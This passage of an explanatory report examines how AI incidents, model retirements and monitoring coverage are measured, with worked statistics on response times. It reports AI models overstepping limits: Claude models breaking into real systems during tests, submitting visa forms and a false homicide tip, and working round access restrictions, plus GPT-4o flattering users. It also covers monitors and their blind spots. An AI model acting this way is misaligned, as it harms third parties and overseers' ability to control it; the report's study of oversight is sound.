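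The new guidance also has a narrower audience. The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and even those banks can depart from it without supervisory criticism.

Even the 2011 guidance set no deadline for switching off a model that a bank had replaced. It called for a record, which would have let an auditor check whether a retired model was still running. Outsiders don't know how many banks kept one, because supervisors treat their examination findings as confidential. A bank still has good reasons to keep the record, such as answering a customer who disputes an old decision.

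### Developers' own schedules

AI developers publish retirement dates mainly so customers can plan. Google's dates for its Gemini models, like some of Anthropic's, have been the earliest dates on which a model might be retired, and Google told developers it would confirm exact dates later.

Developers do retire most models, but they sometimes move the date or make exceptions.

| Model | Original plan | What happened |
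|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex, an early coding model | Close it in March 2023 with a few days' notice | Researchers objected because they needed it to reproduce published results, and OpenAI kept it available to them |
| The first version of GPT-4 offered to developers | Close it on 13 September 2023 | Developers asked for more time. OpenAI extended access until at least June 2024 and eventually set a date of 26 March 2026 |
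| Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 | Retire it on 5 January 2026 | Anthropic retired it from general service, but paying users of its app can still choose it |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Remove it on 7 August 2025 without notice | OpenAI restored it for paying users within days, then removed it on 13 February 2026 |

A developer's on-time rate depends on which retirement date it is measured against. The first version of GPT-4 was about two and a half years late by its original retirement date, but it could still be on time by its last one. Readers can't see this difference in a list that shows only the current retirement date.

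### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users complained, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they had grown attached to its warmer manner. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying users would get GPT-4o back, and he soon promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

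On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Developers could still use GPT-4o in their own applications at that point, so OpenAI had removed the model from one product but had not shut it down.

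OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT 190 days late, measured from the first date. This could be read as poor discipline, because OpenAI had not found out who depended on the model before removing it and then changed its mind under public pressure. If users learn that protest can postpone a shutdown, they have less reason to prepare for the next one, and the company's announced dates become less credible.

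The delay can also be read as the right response to people who had received no warning. OpenAI was replacing the model with a newer one, not withdrawing it in an emergency, and a few more months gave users time to adjust. This seems the better reading of what happened in August. The mistake was to remove the model without notice, and restoring it partly corrected that. The 15 days' notice in 2026 is harder to defend, because it came after Altman's promise and developers who use OpenAI's generally available models get six months.

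However, the users' attachment could also be a reason to retire the model. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered people too much. In November 2025, seven lawsuits in California alleged that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had contributed to suicides and delusions. If those allegations are right, some of the users most upset by losing the model may also have been the most at risk from using it. A sudden shutdown could hurt them too, which is a reason to withdraw the model gradually and offer support, but not to delay indefinitely.

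It also matters who asks for more time. GPT-4o's users asked to keep something they used themselves. Hurricane Score's users were immigration officers, and the people it scored had no say in whether it stayed in use. If the lender's staff asked to keep an old scoring model for another six months because they found it convenient, its errors would harm rejected applicants, not the staff. A postponement is easier to justify when the people who want it also bear the risk, and when the organisation approves it before the original date, gives a reason and sets a new date.

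## How much third-party AI is monitored, and who checks the developers?

The lender in the earlier examples can check whether its own retired model still runs by sending it a test request. For AI it rents, it depends on the supplier for most of what it knows. Third-party monitoring coverage has two senses, a customer's and a developer's, each with its own formula. The second example in the table is invented.

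| Whose coverage | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's | suppliers' AI systems that the customer monitors ÷ all AI systems it gets from suppliers | The lender monitors one of its three: 33% |
| A developer's | the developer's models that independent outsiders examined in the period ÷ all models the developer runs, including internal ones | Outsiders examined six of a developer's eight public models and none of its four internal ones: 6 of 12, or 50% |

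If this developer left out its internal models, it could report 75%. This omission would be serious because the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

### What counts as monitoring

Customers may use "monitoring" to mean anything from sending a supplier a yearly questionnaire to checking every conversation as it happens. The table shows how soon different methods would have revealed the wrong interest rate that the lender's chatbot began quoting one Monday morning.

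| Method | What the lender does | When it would notice the wrong rate |
|---|---|---|
| Annual questionnaire | Asks the supplier how it tests and secures the chatbot | Probably never |
| Change notices | Tests the chatbot whenever the supplier announces an update | The same day, if the supplier announces it |
| Scheduled tests | Asks the chatbot the same 50 questions every Friday | Friday |
| Sampled conversations | Has staff read 100 random conversations a week | Within a week or so, if the error is common |
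| Live logs with alerts | Has software compare every quoted rate with the price list and page someone about a mismatch | Within minutes |

Sampling works well for common errors and badly for rare ones. If 2% of conversations contain a wrong rate, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% do, the chance is about 10%.

A coverage figure needs to state the minimum standard for counting a system as monitored. Suppose an insurer buys 20 AI systems. It has questionnaires on file for 18, runs monthly tests on nine and has live alerts for three. Its coverage is 90%, 45% or 15%, depending on which of these counts as monitoring. A board that reads "90% monitored" will probably imagine something closer to live alerts than to questionnaires.

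Live alerts aren't worth having for everything. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts burden the people who check them. Logs of customers' conversations also put privacy at risk, even after anonymisation, because attackers can sometimes work out who the customers were. For a tool that suggests email subject lines, a questionnaire may be enough.

### Which systems to count

Suppose the two systems without a questionnaire handle 70% of the requests the insurer sends to suppliers' AI. Its coverage by system is still 90% (18 of 20), but its coverage by use, the share of requests that go to monitored systems, is only 30%. This could easily happen if one of the two is a general office assistant, because staff use such a tool all day and for so many purposes that nobody knows what to check.

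Coverage by use has its own weakness, as some invented figures for the lender show.

| System | Requests a month | Monitored? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer chatbot | 40,000 | Yes |
| Fraud detector | 150,000 | No |
| Tool for sorting job applications | 200 | No |

The lender's coverage is 33% by system and 21% by use. If it also monitored the fraud detector, coverage by use would rise to 99.9%, but nobody would be checking the tool that helps decide who gets an interview. That tool is the only one of the three that the EU AI Act clearly treats as high-risk. An organisation can avoid this problem by publishing both percentages with a list of the systems it doesn't monitor.

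Both percentages are also accurate only if the AI inventory is complete, which it seldom is. Staff may paste documents into a free chatbot that nobody approved. Suppliers may add AI to software that had none when the customer bought it. For example, the company that runs the lender's phone system might switch on automatic call summaries. The lender reviewed that system years ago as an ordinary phone system, so it has no reason to look again.

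If the insurer discovered five unlisted systems, its coverage would fall from 18 of 20 (90%) to 18 of 25 (72%), though it was monitoring as much as before. A sudden drop in coverage can therefore be good news, because it can mean that the insurer has found AI it didn't know about. The insurer could look for unlisted AI in expense claims and in records of which websites its computers contact. It could also require suppliers by contract to give notice before they add an AI feature or change the model behind one. These measures would not reveal AI that employees use on their own phones.

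### What a customer cannot see

Even with live logs, a customer sees only what it sends to the system and what comes back. It usually can't see the model's weights or training data, the supplier's hidden instructions to the model, or complaints from other customers. The supplier may also replace the model without changing the product's name. A customer can detect changes in the answers by rerunning a fixed set of test questions, but can't tell from the results what caused them.

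The supplier has the technical records but may not know that an answer is wrong. If the chatbot quotes a rate of 4.9%, the supplier's engineers can't tell whether the lender's real rate is 4.9% or 6.9%. The lender could reduce this information gap by sending the supplier its current price list and requiring the supplier to pass on incidents that other customers have had with the same chatbot.

### How often people notice before monitors do

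The best figures on detection come from Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used the company's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. They selected incidents that were no longer open and that either involved a generative AI service or had a word such as "GPT" in the title. They compared these hundreds of thousands of incidents with an equal number from other cloud services.

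| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, not automated monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate, in units that conceal the real times | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Monitoring missed more real incidents and raised more false alarms for the AI services. Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the misses: 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. One monitor in the study, for instance, raises an alert when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. The lender's chatbot would never have triggered it, because every call succeeded even though the answers were wrong. Users often had to report such failures themselves.

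Late or vague reports also seem to have slowed the repairs. Incidents that people report often go to the wrong team first, which Chen and colleagues link to the AI incidents taking about 70% longer to mitigate.

The 38.3% is a share of detected incidents only, so the monitors' share of all incidents was probably lower than the 61.7% that the study implies. However, some of the incidents that people reported might have set off a monitor later. The data come from one company and end before AI agents were common. In a smaller sample of severe incidents, only 14.5% involved bad output and the rest were slow services and failed deployments, so the study covers reliability much better than harm.

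### Why deployed AI is hard to monitor

*Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the difficulties that practitioners face. It was written for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed the research literature. The work drew on more than 200 experts and 87 papers, according to *NIST AI 800-4* (2026), a summary by the software company Airia.

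A digest by the consultancy iason lists several of the difficulties, and the lender would meet most of them:

- **Drift.** Accuracy can decline gradually, as with the lender's scoring model.
- **Ground truth.** To measure errors, an organisation needs to know the right answers. The lender has to wait years to learn whether an accepted applicant repays, and it never learns whether a rejected one would have.
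- **Fragmented logs.** Nobody has matched the supplier's records of the chatbot with the complaints that the lender received.
- **Feedback between people and AI.** If loan officers come to trust the model's scores, they stop making the independent judgements that would expose its mistakes.

Cost, privacy and a shortage of skilled staff add to these problems. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* also mentions gaps in standards and data sharing. The practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor, so there is probably no common standard for comparing organisations' coverage figures. The NIST report identifies the problems but doesn't measure how common each one is.

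### The incidents that Anthropic found in its records

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfiguration in another company's test environment had connected them to the internet. Like the lender, Anthropic relied on a supplier's system and had not noticed that it was faulty.

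Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found four incidents. It first used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, Anthropic came across another set of tests with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

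The first search missed the fourth incident because Anthropic had not chosen to examine the transcripts from that incident. In effect, the inventory was incomplete, but a coverage figure based on it would still have been 100%.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

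An outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a further case when it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its findings on 4 August.

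Milder cases took longer to emerge. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked round a restriction to get data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and considered the real-world effects minimal.

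The 20 visa forms appear to be among these cases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that tests of Claude had produced 20 applications for temporary visas on the State Department's website, one in May 2026 and 19 in August. The tests had also sent a made-up report of a homicide to Philadelphia authorities. Officials had not processed any of the applications when they were discovered. If nobody found the May application until after the others, it went unnoticed for three months while the same fault produced 19 more.

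Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since ended live web access for its internal evaluations. That removes one source of these incidents without anyone having to detect them.

Monitors can also stop working without anyone noticing. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that checks for dangerous content. The gap affected Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks. An organisation that counts a system as monitored should therefore regularly test the monitor, for instance by sending it a harmless example it should flag.

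### Estimating the incidents that nobody found

An organisation with two separate ways of finding incidents can estimate how many it missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch and mark some fish, release them, catch a second batch and see how many already have marks.

Suppose a company's own staff found 60 incidents last year and outsiders found 40, with 24 incidents on both lists. The staff therefore found 24 of the outsiders' 40, or 60%. If they found the same share of all incidents, their 60 must be 60% of the total, which makes the total 100. In general:

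estimated total = (found by staff × found by outsiders) ÷ found by both = (60 × 40) ÷ 24 = 100

Together, the two lists contain 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different incidents, so an estimated 24 are on neither list. (This equals the overlap only by coincidence.) Allowing only for chance, the true total could be anywhere from about 80 to 120.

The method assumes that the two channels are independent, so that an incident on the outsiders' list is no more and no less likely to be on the staff's list than any other incident. In practice, this is often false:

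- **Some incidents are easier for everyone to find.** A chatbot that insults customers will probably appear on both lists, while one that slightly misstates a fee may appear on neither. The overlap is then too large, which makes the estimate too low. If there were another 50 incidents that neither group could have noticed, the formula would still give 100 when the true total was 150.
- **One channel informs the other.** If staff add every outside complaint to their own list, the overlap grows and the estimate again comes out too low. The company needs to record who found each incident without help.
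- **The channels look in different places.** If staff mostly find technical faults and outsiders mostly find unfair decisions, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high. With an overlap of 12 instead of 24, the formula gives 200.

The first two problems are probably more common, so it is usually safer to treat the result as a minimum.

The formula is of little use with small numbers, as Anthropic's searches show. The first search found three incidents and the second found four, including all three from the first. The estimated total is therefore (3 × 4) ÷ 3 = 4, which implies that none were missed. But the searches weren't independent. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents before the second search, and both searches used AI to read transcripts, so they may have missed the same incidents. The size of the second search is better evidence than this estimate that few severe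 incidents remain undetected in those records.

Outside monitoring is more useful when it draws on evidence different from the developer's. For example, Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

### What developers publish about their monitoring

Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers for practices that follow a model's release, and marked each one as explicit, vague or absent.

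| Practice | Explicit | Vague | No mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for people who report flaws | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Incident response and investigation | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Red-teaming | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Ways for employees to raise concerns | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Tracing outputs or failures downstream | 2 | 0 | 9 |

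The bottom row matters most to a customer such as the lender. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA described a way to monitor a model's behaviour or outputs after other companies had built products on it. Most of these developers therefore gave customers no published reason to expect anyone upstream to notice a failure in such a product.

The survey measures what companies write down, and Sidhu and colleagues caution that this doesn't capture everything companies do. For instance, the survey classes OpenAI's monitoring of outputs as vague, although OpenAI later described its monitors in detail in its report on the Hugging Face incident. A company can also describe a process clearly but follow it badly. A count like this is therefore a reasonable way for customers to decide what to ask developers, but not to judge which developer is safest.

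The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In the 2025 editions, a panel of outside experts read evidence on more than 30 indicators and gave each company a letter grade in six areas. Incident reporting was one of several indicators under information sharing and had no grade of its own. A developer that reported incidents poorly could therefore partly offset that by, for example, publishing the instructions it gives its models. The experts relied mainly on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so they could credit a promise to report incidents but had little means of checking whether the company kept it.

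### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outsiders need to see more than public documents to find out whether monitoring works. METR tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that the four developers were using internally.

METR later reviewed one company's argument more closely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, partly because safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. An appendix described how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models, including automated reviews of past activity and controls that block some actions.

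Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

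METR read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led the reviewers to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, that reassurance will weaken as the models improve, unless the monitoring improves too.

The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and did not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

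METR had much wider access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI could automate AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its Risk Report and a large amount of other unpublished data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

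METR had wider access in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but readers could not see most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. In the October review, METR saw less but published everything it saw. A developer's coverage figure should therefore record both how much outsiders saw and how much they could publish.

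### Is METR independent enough?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check the company's safety practices and report incidents. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and an auditor. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares its offices with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

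METR's later reviews weaken the first criticism a little. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have called its risk report far from adequate. The point about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic can stop inviting METR, and METR can't make Anthropic fix a weak monitor. METR's reviews are useful evidence, but they depend on Anthropic's continued cooperation. A legal right of access would solve that problem, though it wouldn't provide the skilled staff that the reviews need.

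### Why developers limit access

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible reason to hide research methods, for safety as well as commercial reasons, because faster rivals could add to the pressure to cut corners. It is a weaker reason to hide how well a safeguard performs, because a competitor would learn little about how to train a model from the number of hours an alert went unanswered.

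Security is sometimes a better reason to withhold details. In its October account, Anthropic did not name the organisations whose websites Claude had misused, partly because they asked it not to and partly because the details could expose weaknesses in their systems. Details about a monitor's blind spots could also help an attacker, or a model that later read them, evade the monitor. Developers also have to protect the people whose conversations appear in their logs.

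Companies sometimes withhold numbers, citing only policy. Microsoft let Chen and colleagues publish repair times only in units that conceal the actual hours. Readers can see that the company's AI incidents took about 70% longer to mitigate than other incidents, but not whether that meant an extra hour or an extra day.

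## Why can average response times mislead?

Microsoft's repair times would be hard to interpret even if they were given in hours, because they are averages. An average response time can fall while a company gets slower at handling every kind of incident, and it can rise because staff closed an old case.

### One long incident can dominate the mean

Suppose the lender contains nine incidents in 2 hours each and a tenth in 400 hours. The mean is 418 ÷ 10 = 41.8 hours, although no incident took close to 41.8 hours. The median is 2 hours, which matches nine of the incidents but hides the one that lasted more than two weeks. It would still be 2 hours if that incident had lasted 4,000. With so few incidents, the lender would do better to write "nine took 2 hours and one took 400".

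Real incident times are usually lopsided too, though less extremely. In *Measuring Incident Duration*, Benninghoff (2025) used one company's outages to build a model in which durations follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. Half of all incidents in the model end within 70 minutes and 95% within about nine hours. The mean is 153 minutes, more than twice the median, and about 73% of incidents are shorter than the mean.

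For data of this shape, Benninghoff prefers the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and converts the result back into hours. The lender's geometric mean is 3.4 hours. This describes a typical incident better than 41.8 hours does, but it still doesn't show that one incident lasted 400 hours.

### The mix of incidents can change

A company may also handle different kinds of incident from one year to the next. In this invented example, the company gets slower at responding to both severe and minor incidents.

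| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Severe incidents | 10, averaging 40 hours | 10, averaging 44 hours |
| Minor incidents | 10, averaging 4 hours | 90, averaging 5 hours |
| Mean of all incidents | 22 hours | 8.9 hours |

Response times rose by 10% for severe incidents and 25% for minor ones, but the overall mean fell by 60% because the company recorded 80 more minor incidents. Perhaps it bought better monitoring and now notices small faults it used to miss, which would be good news but wouldn't mean it was responding faster.

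The company can remove the effect of the mix by applying year two's times to year one's incidents, which gives an average of (10 × 44 + 10 × 5) ÷ 20 = 24.5 hours. That is about 11% longer than year one's average of 22 hours.

A changing mix of incidents can also make a company look worse. Chen and colleagues found that Microsoft's AI incidents took longer to handle than its other incidents. Given that gap, if AI incidents rose from 10% to 50% of the total, the overall average would increase by about 27%, even if neither kind took longer than before.

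Incidents of similar severity can need very different repairs. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 high-severity incidents on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models. In April 2025, three-quarters of incidents were mitigated within about 32 hours of onset. In May, this 75th-percentile time rose to about 49 hours.

They attribute the rise to the time taken by manual work, especially urgent changes to code or configuration, which engineers have to validate. Engineers made such changes in 28% of the incidents. In another 48% they only monitored the incident, for example because the fault cleared up by itself. A month with more faults that need new code will therefore have a longer average response time, even if the engineers work as fast as ever.

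### Small samples can hide real improvements

If a company buys a tool that shortens every incident by 10%, its average incident length may not show the improvement. Davidovič (2021) tested this in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report, using simulations based on three companies' incident records. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.

In each simulation, Davidovič drew two groups of roughly 50 to 300 incidents, depending on the company, from one company's record. He shortened the durations in one group by 10%, to simulate a new tool working exactly as promised, and compared the groups' mean durations. He repeated this many times. Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, gives the size of each company's record, and FireHydrant's *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes the results.

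| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in 2019 | 173 | 103 | 609 |
| Runs in which the mean got worse | 38% | 40% | 20% |
| Runs in which the mean improved by at least 15 minutes | 49% | 50% | 64% |

A useless tool would make the mean look worse in about half the runs by chance. For companies A and B, a tool that always worked made the mean look worse only slightly less often. A manager at Company B who judged the tool by its effect on the mean would have had a 40% chance of concluding that it had made things worse.

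Davidovič also ran simulations in which nothing changed, and in many of them the mean still appeared to get much shorter or longer. In Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), the blogger Lorin Hochstein drew 25 made-up incidents a month from a single distribution with a true mean of 15 minutes. The monthly mean began below 5 minutes, rose to about 12 in the third month, seemed to improve steadily until the eighth and then rose sharply in the twelfth. These changes were all due to chance, but a manager could easily have invented a reason for each one.

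Hochstein used a power-law distribution, which produces extremely long incidents much more often than a lognormal one. He believes that real incidents follow a power law but offers no evidence in the post. If he is right, a company may never record enough incidents to get a reliable average, whereas with lognormal durations it could get one by recording more incidents. Hochstein cites a calculation by the statistician Nassim Nicholas Taleb that a reliable average takes over a billion times as many observations for one common power law as for a bell curve.

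Benninghoff thinks the lognormal distribution fits better and calculates how many incidents a company would need to detect an improvement. In his simulations, he compares the geometric means of a "before" group and an "after" group, and counts an improvement as detected if it is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Incidents in each group | True reduction in duration | Runs that detected it |
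|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 25% | 38% |
| 100 | 50% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 76% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 96% |

A company with 100 incidents a year could tell within two years that it had halved its response times. It would need 40 years of records from before the change and 40 from after to detect a 10% improvement reliably. The lender, with perhaps a dozen AI incidents a year, is unlikely to detect anything but a very large change.

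The rise from 32 to 49 hours at Microsoft may be due to chance. If the durations varied as much as in Benninghoff's model, and the 156 incidents were spread evenly across the three months, chance alone would produce a change at least that large between about one pair of months in five. Ranganathan and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the rise, but three months of data can't establish it.

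### Longer incidents are not always worse

Nash ran the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of public reports about software failures. For its 2022 edition, the VOID repeated Davidovič's experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. In a talk that year, *Rethinking Reliability*, Nash said the average got worse in about a third of the runs even though the simulated improvement always worked.

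Verica, the company behind the VOID, also compared how long those incidents lasted with how severe the companies had rated them. It found no correlation, apart from tiny effects at two companies. One of the longest incidents, at the video company Wistia, lasted 116 hours but involved only an update to some logs and didn't worry the company much. Verica concluded that it was time to stop using MTTR.

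This evidence is weaker than it looks because the severity ratings came from status pages, where each company decides what counts as "major". Companies also tend to put more people on severe incidents, which may shorten those incidents and hide the harm each extra hour does. And the VOID mostly covers outages, which customers notice quickly, whereas an AI system can keep giving wrong answers for months.

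The VOID's finding is a good reason not to rank different incidents by length, but any given fault is still usually worse the longer it lasts.

### Incidents that are still open

An incident that nobody has contained yet has no end time, so many companies leave it out of the average. The longest incidents are the most likely to be left out. Suppose a company has had eight incidents when it prepares its yearly report. It contained five of them, after 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20 hours. The other three are still uncontained after 4, 100 and 300 hours. The mean for the five contained incidents is 6.2 hours, which makes the company look faster than it is.

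If staff contained the oldest incident that afternoon, the mean would rise to 55 hours, and the company would look nine times slower because it had dealt with its worst problem.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, avoids this problem. Lefler's *When the Clock Starts Ticking* applies the best-known survival analysis technique, the Kaplan-Meier method, to 800 simulated business disruptions. The method treats the time an open incident has lasted so far as a minimum for its total duration.

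Each time somebody contains an incident, the method calculates what share of the incidents known to have lasted that long remained open. It multiplies these shares together to estimate the chance that an incident is still open after a given number of hours.

| Hours since recognition | Incidents known to have lasted this long | Contained at this point | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
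| 1 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 88% |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 88% × 6/7 = 75% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 75% × 5/6 = 63% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 63% × 3/4 = 47% |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 47% × 2/3 = 31% |

The incident that has been open for 4 hours counts in the first three rows but not in later ones, because nobody knows whether it will last 5 hours. That is why the number in the second column falls from six to four.

The estimated share of incidents still open first drops below half at 5 hours, which is the median, compared with 3 hours for the closed incidents alone. The bottom row matters more because the method estimates that 31% of incidents last longer than 20 hours, while all the closed incidents ended within that time. The method can't give a mean because nobody knows how long the last two incidents will go on.

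The method assumes that an open incident is about as likely to end soon as any other incident of the same age. This is reasonable if incidents are open only because the company had to report on a particular day, but less so if staff have stopped working on the hardest cases. In that case, even 31% is probably too low.

### Incidents that nobody has detected

Survival analysis can't account for incidents that nobody has detected, because they aren't in the records and so have no known minimum duration. It can use the 300-hour incident because the company knows that it exists and when staff recognised it. Comparing two independent sources can show roughly how many incidents are missing, but not how long they have lasted.

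Averages leave out faults that nobody has noticed yet. This particularly affects the time to detect, and it makes recent months look better than they were. Suppose a company notices half of its faults after one day and the other half after six months. A January report on faults that began in December can include only the ones staff noticed quickly, so it will give an average of one day, when the true average is about three months.

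Anthropic took about seven months to find an incident from January 2026, so any report of average response times published that spring would have omitted it. A company can partly correct for this by recalculating each period's average a year or two later and publishing the revision, but the revised figure will still omit faults the company never notices.

### When an average is good enough

Averages are popular for sensible reasons. *What does good incident management look like?*, a guide from the software company incident.io, describes them as well known, easy to calculate and intuitive, but warns against relying on them alone. A lender with no incident records would learn something from tracking an average.

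Averages also work well when incidents are numerous and alike. Benninghoff mentions Backblaze, a storage company with enough hard disks for its failure statistics to be meaningful. If a chatbot crashed 5,000 times a year and the same automatic restart fixed it every time, a rise in the mean response time from 20 to 25 seconds would probably be real and worth investigating.

Another advantage of the mean over the median is that multiplying it by the number of incidents gives the total time. The lender's ten incidents lasted a total of 418 hours. If each hour harmed about the same number of customers, the 400-hour incident did almost all of the damage, and a summary that gave it little weight would be misleading. In that case the mean describes the past year fairly, but it still predicts the next year poorly, because that year may or may not include another 400-hour incident.

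Nash would drop MTTR and study individual incidents instead. Benninghoff agrees about the mean but thinks it's a mistake to discard durations altogether, because researchers can pool them. Eighty organisations with 100 incidents a year each could supply in one year the data that one organisation would need 80 years to collect. This seems right, and a regulator that receives reports from many companies could pool their data. This would work only if all the companies measured durations between the same two timestamps.

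### Better summaries

Managers will probably keep asking for a number. In a 2025 talk, Datadog reliability engineers de Vesine and Luck argued that engineers can't simply tell the business to stop measuring and need to offer alternatives.

Rootly's *Incident response metrics* recommends publishing the median and the 90th percentile next to the mean. These describe a typical incident and a bad one, but they need a reasonable number of incidents. For the lender's ten incidents, Excel's two percentile functions give 90th percentiles of 41.8 and 360.2 hours. Another common method, taking the ninth of the ten values in ascending order, gives 2 hours. Percentiles don't solve the problem of small samples either, as Davidovič found that the median and the 95th percentile were also poor at detecting a 10% improvement.

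The lender could report the **share of incidents over a limit**, such as one in ten taking longer than 24 hours to contain. This figure is easy to understand, and one extreme incident can't distort it. It also handles most open incidents, because one that has already lasted 300 hours has clearly passed the limit. But a 25-hour incident counts the same as a 400-hour one, and small samples are still a problem. If 3 out of 20 incidents exceed the limit, the observed share is 15%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

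The same approach works for detection. The software company GitLab wants its own systems to detect more than 80% of its most severe incidents before the first customer report, according to its *Incident Metrics*. An incident counts only if an alert had fired by the time somebody created the incident record, so staff can't improve the figure by linking an alert afterwards.

In the two-year example, separate figures for each severity level would have shown that both kinds of incident were taking longer. The company should publish the number of incidents next to each figure, because splitting the data makes every sample smaller. It could then follow the 90 minor incidents on a control chart, which plots each result against the range expected from past variation. Hochstein tried this with the internet company Cloudflare's public records in Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical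 process control* (2025), but warned that his results were probably very unreliable. He didn't know how the time at which Cloudflare marked an incident as resolved related to the time at which customers stopped having problems, which a company could check for its own incidents.

Ten severe incidents a year are too few for most statistics, but managers can read a full timeline of each one. Nash suggests also recording how many people and teams worked on an incident, which shows how hard the response was to coordinate. OpenAI's timeline for July 2026 shows that responders let the test continue after the first alert, which no average or percentile of its response times would have revealed.

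## How can response and retirement targets be gamed?

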